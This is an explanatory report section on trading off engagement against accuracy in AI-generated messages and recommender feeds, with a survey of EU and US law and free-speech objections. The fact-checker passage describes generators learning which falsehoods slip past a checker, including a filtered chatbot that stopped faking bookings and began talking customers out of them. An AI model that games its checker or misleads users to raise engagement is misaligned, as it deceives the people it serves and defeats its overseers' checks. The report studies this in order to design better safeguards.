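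### An accuracy limit and an accuracy reward

A ranker can demote a false post that somebody else wrote, but a text generator writes the falsehood itself. Developers can discourage this by adding accuracy to the reward or by setting a limit that no message may break. In symbols:

- Accuracy term: maximise engagement + λ × accuracy
- Accuracy constraint: maximise engagement, but only among messages with accuracy of at least c

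λ sets how much engagement the developer will give up for accuracy. In the earlier example, the accurate message about colds drew clicks from 15% of readers and the false one from 16%. If accuracy is worth two percentage points, the accurate message is chosen, with a score of 17 against 16. But if the generator later produces a false claim that draws 20%, that claim is chosen instead. A constraint against false claims would exclude it regardless of how many clicks it would get.

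Baidu's quality reward for its advertisements is an accuracy term, which it combines with other aims. The penalties in the Old Bailey experiment were also terms, and they reduced false claims but did not eliminate them. Slingshot uses a constraint, on safety rather than accuracy, under which a proposal cannot win if it does worse on safety tests.

A constraint works as intended only if it applies to every message. If a company requires 95% of messages to be accurate on average, a system that maximises engagement will use the remaining 5% where falsehood increases engagement most, which could be on the few readers who are easiest to mislead. However, a strict constraint may block true messages that the checker cannot confirm.

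Both methods need a fact-checker, usually another model, and selection can amplify the checker's few errors. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 messages, of which 100 are false. The checker rejects 95% of the false messages and 5% of the true ones, leaving 5 false and 855 true. A message picked at random from these would be false about 0.6% of the time.

But the system picks the message with the highest predicted engagement. If engagement follows a bell curve, and false messages average one standard deviation higher than true ones, the message it picks will be false about 9% of the time, compared with about 70% without the checker. The checker still prevents most of the harm, but the system picks a false message about 15 times as often as you would expect from the 0.6%.

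That calculation assumes that the checker's errors are random. They probably won't be if the generator is trained on the checker's verdicts, because it can learn which kinds of falsehood get through. A checker that detects only invented numbers, for example, will miss every misleading omission. Williams and colleagues saw this kind of adaptation when their filtered chatbot stopped faking bookings and began talking customers out of them.

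Developers should measure accuracy with a checker that was not used in training. They should also have people read a sample of the messages selected for sending, because a random sample of everything the generator wrote would mostly contain messages that nobody will see.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, whether their services, including their recommender systems, create serious risks to elections, public health, children and the like. The platforms must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

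The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its recommender, broke the law. Private groups can also sue. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed not based on profiling and to keep that setting, after a digital rights group complained that the apps kept switching people back.

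Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to systems that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if that was not their objective, so it can cover tactics that a model learned without instructions. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An advertisement that exaggerates to win a click would rarely cause enough harm to be banned.

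In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing "addictive feeds" to people under 18. Broadly, these are feeds that select posts using data about the user. Each state's attorney general enforces its law. New York's law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation and takes effect only after the attorney general finalizes the detailed rules she proposed in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court declined to block the main restrictions in California's law while an industry lawsuit continued.

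None of these laws requires a feed to be accurate. The European risk assessments come closest, because they may require a company to consider how its ranking spreads false claims about voting or medicine. The American laws limit the use of personal data, but a feed can mislead children without using any.

### Objections about speech and effectiveness

Critics say that when a government regulates ranking, it regulates speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions to remove or demote posts under its own standards as protected expression. But the majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. A feed trained purely on engagement may therefore have weaker protection than one whose owners enforce quality standards.

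The objection is strongest against a legal duty to rank by accuracy, since officials would have to decide which disputed claims are true. It is weaker against rules on testing, disclosure or the use of personal data, which apply whatever a post says. Even these rules can affect speech indirectly, because a company that fears a large fine may demote lawful posts to be safe.

People who have worked at large platforms raise a different objection in Lawfare, that companies do not optimise for engagement alone because a platform must also keep its users' experience healthy to last. The long-term results from Facebook and YouTube support this, but they also show that a harmful change can look profitable for months, so companies may still get it wrong.

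A non-profiled feed can show people more posts from untrustworthy sources if it is chronological. In the 2020 election experiment, moving people to a chronological feed increased the share of such posts by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The rankings it replaced already included quality signals, so these results are good evidence for using quality signals but weak evidence for ranking by engagement alone. A platform could also offer a non-profiled feed that ranks posts by quality ratings that are the same for everyone.

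Few people may use the option, however. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms at most a few per cent of users use the ranking controls. Defaults reach far more people. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn that setting on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when Meta had turned it on for them.
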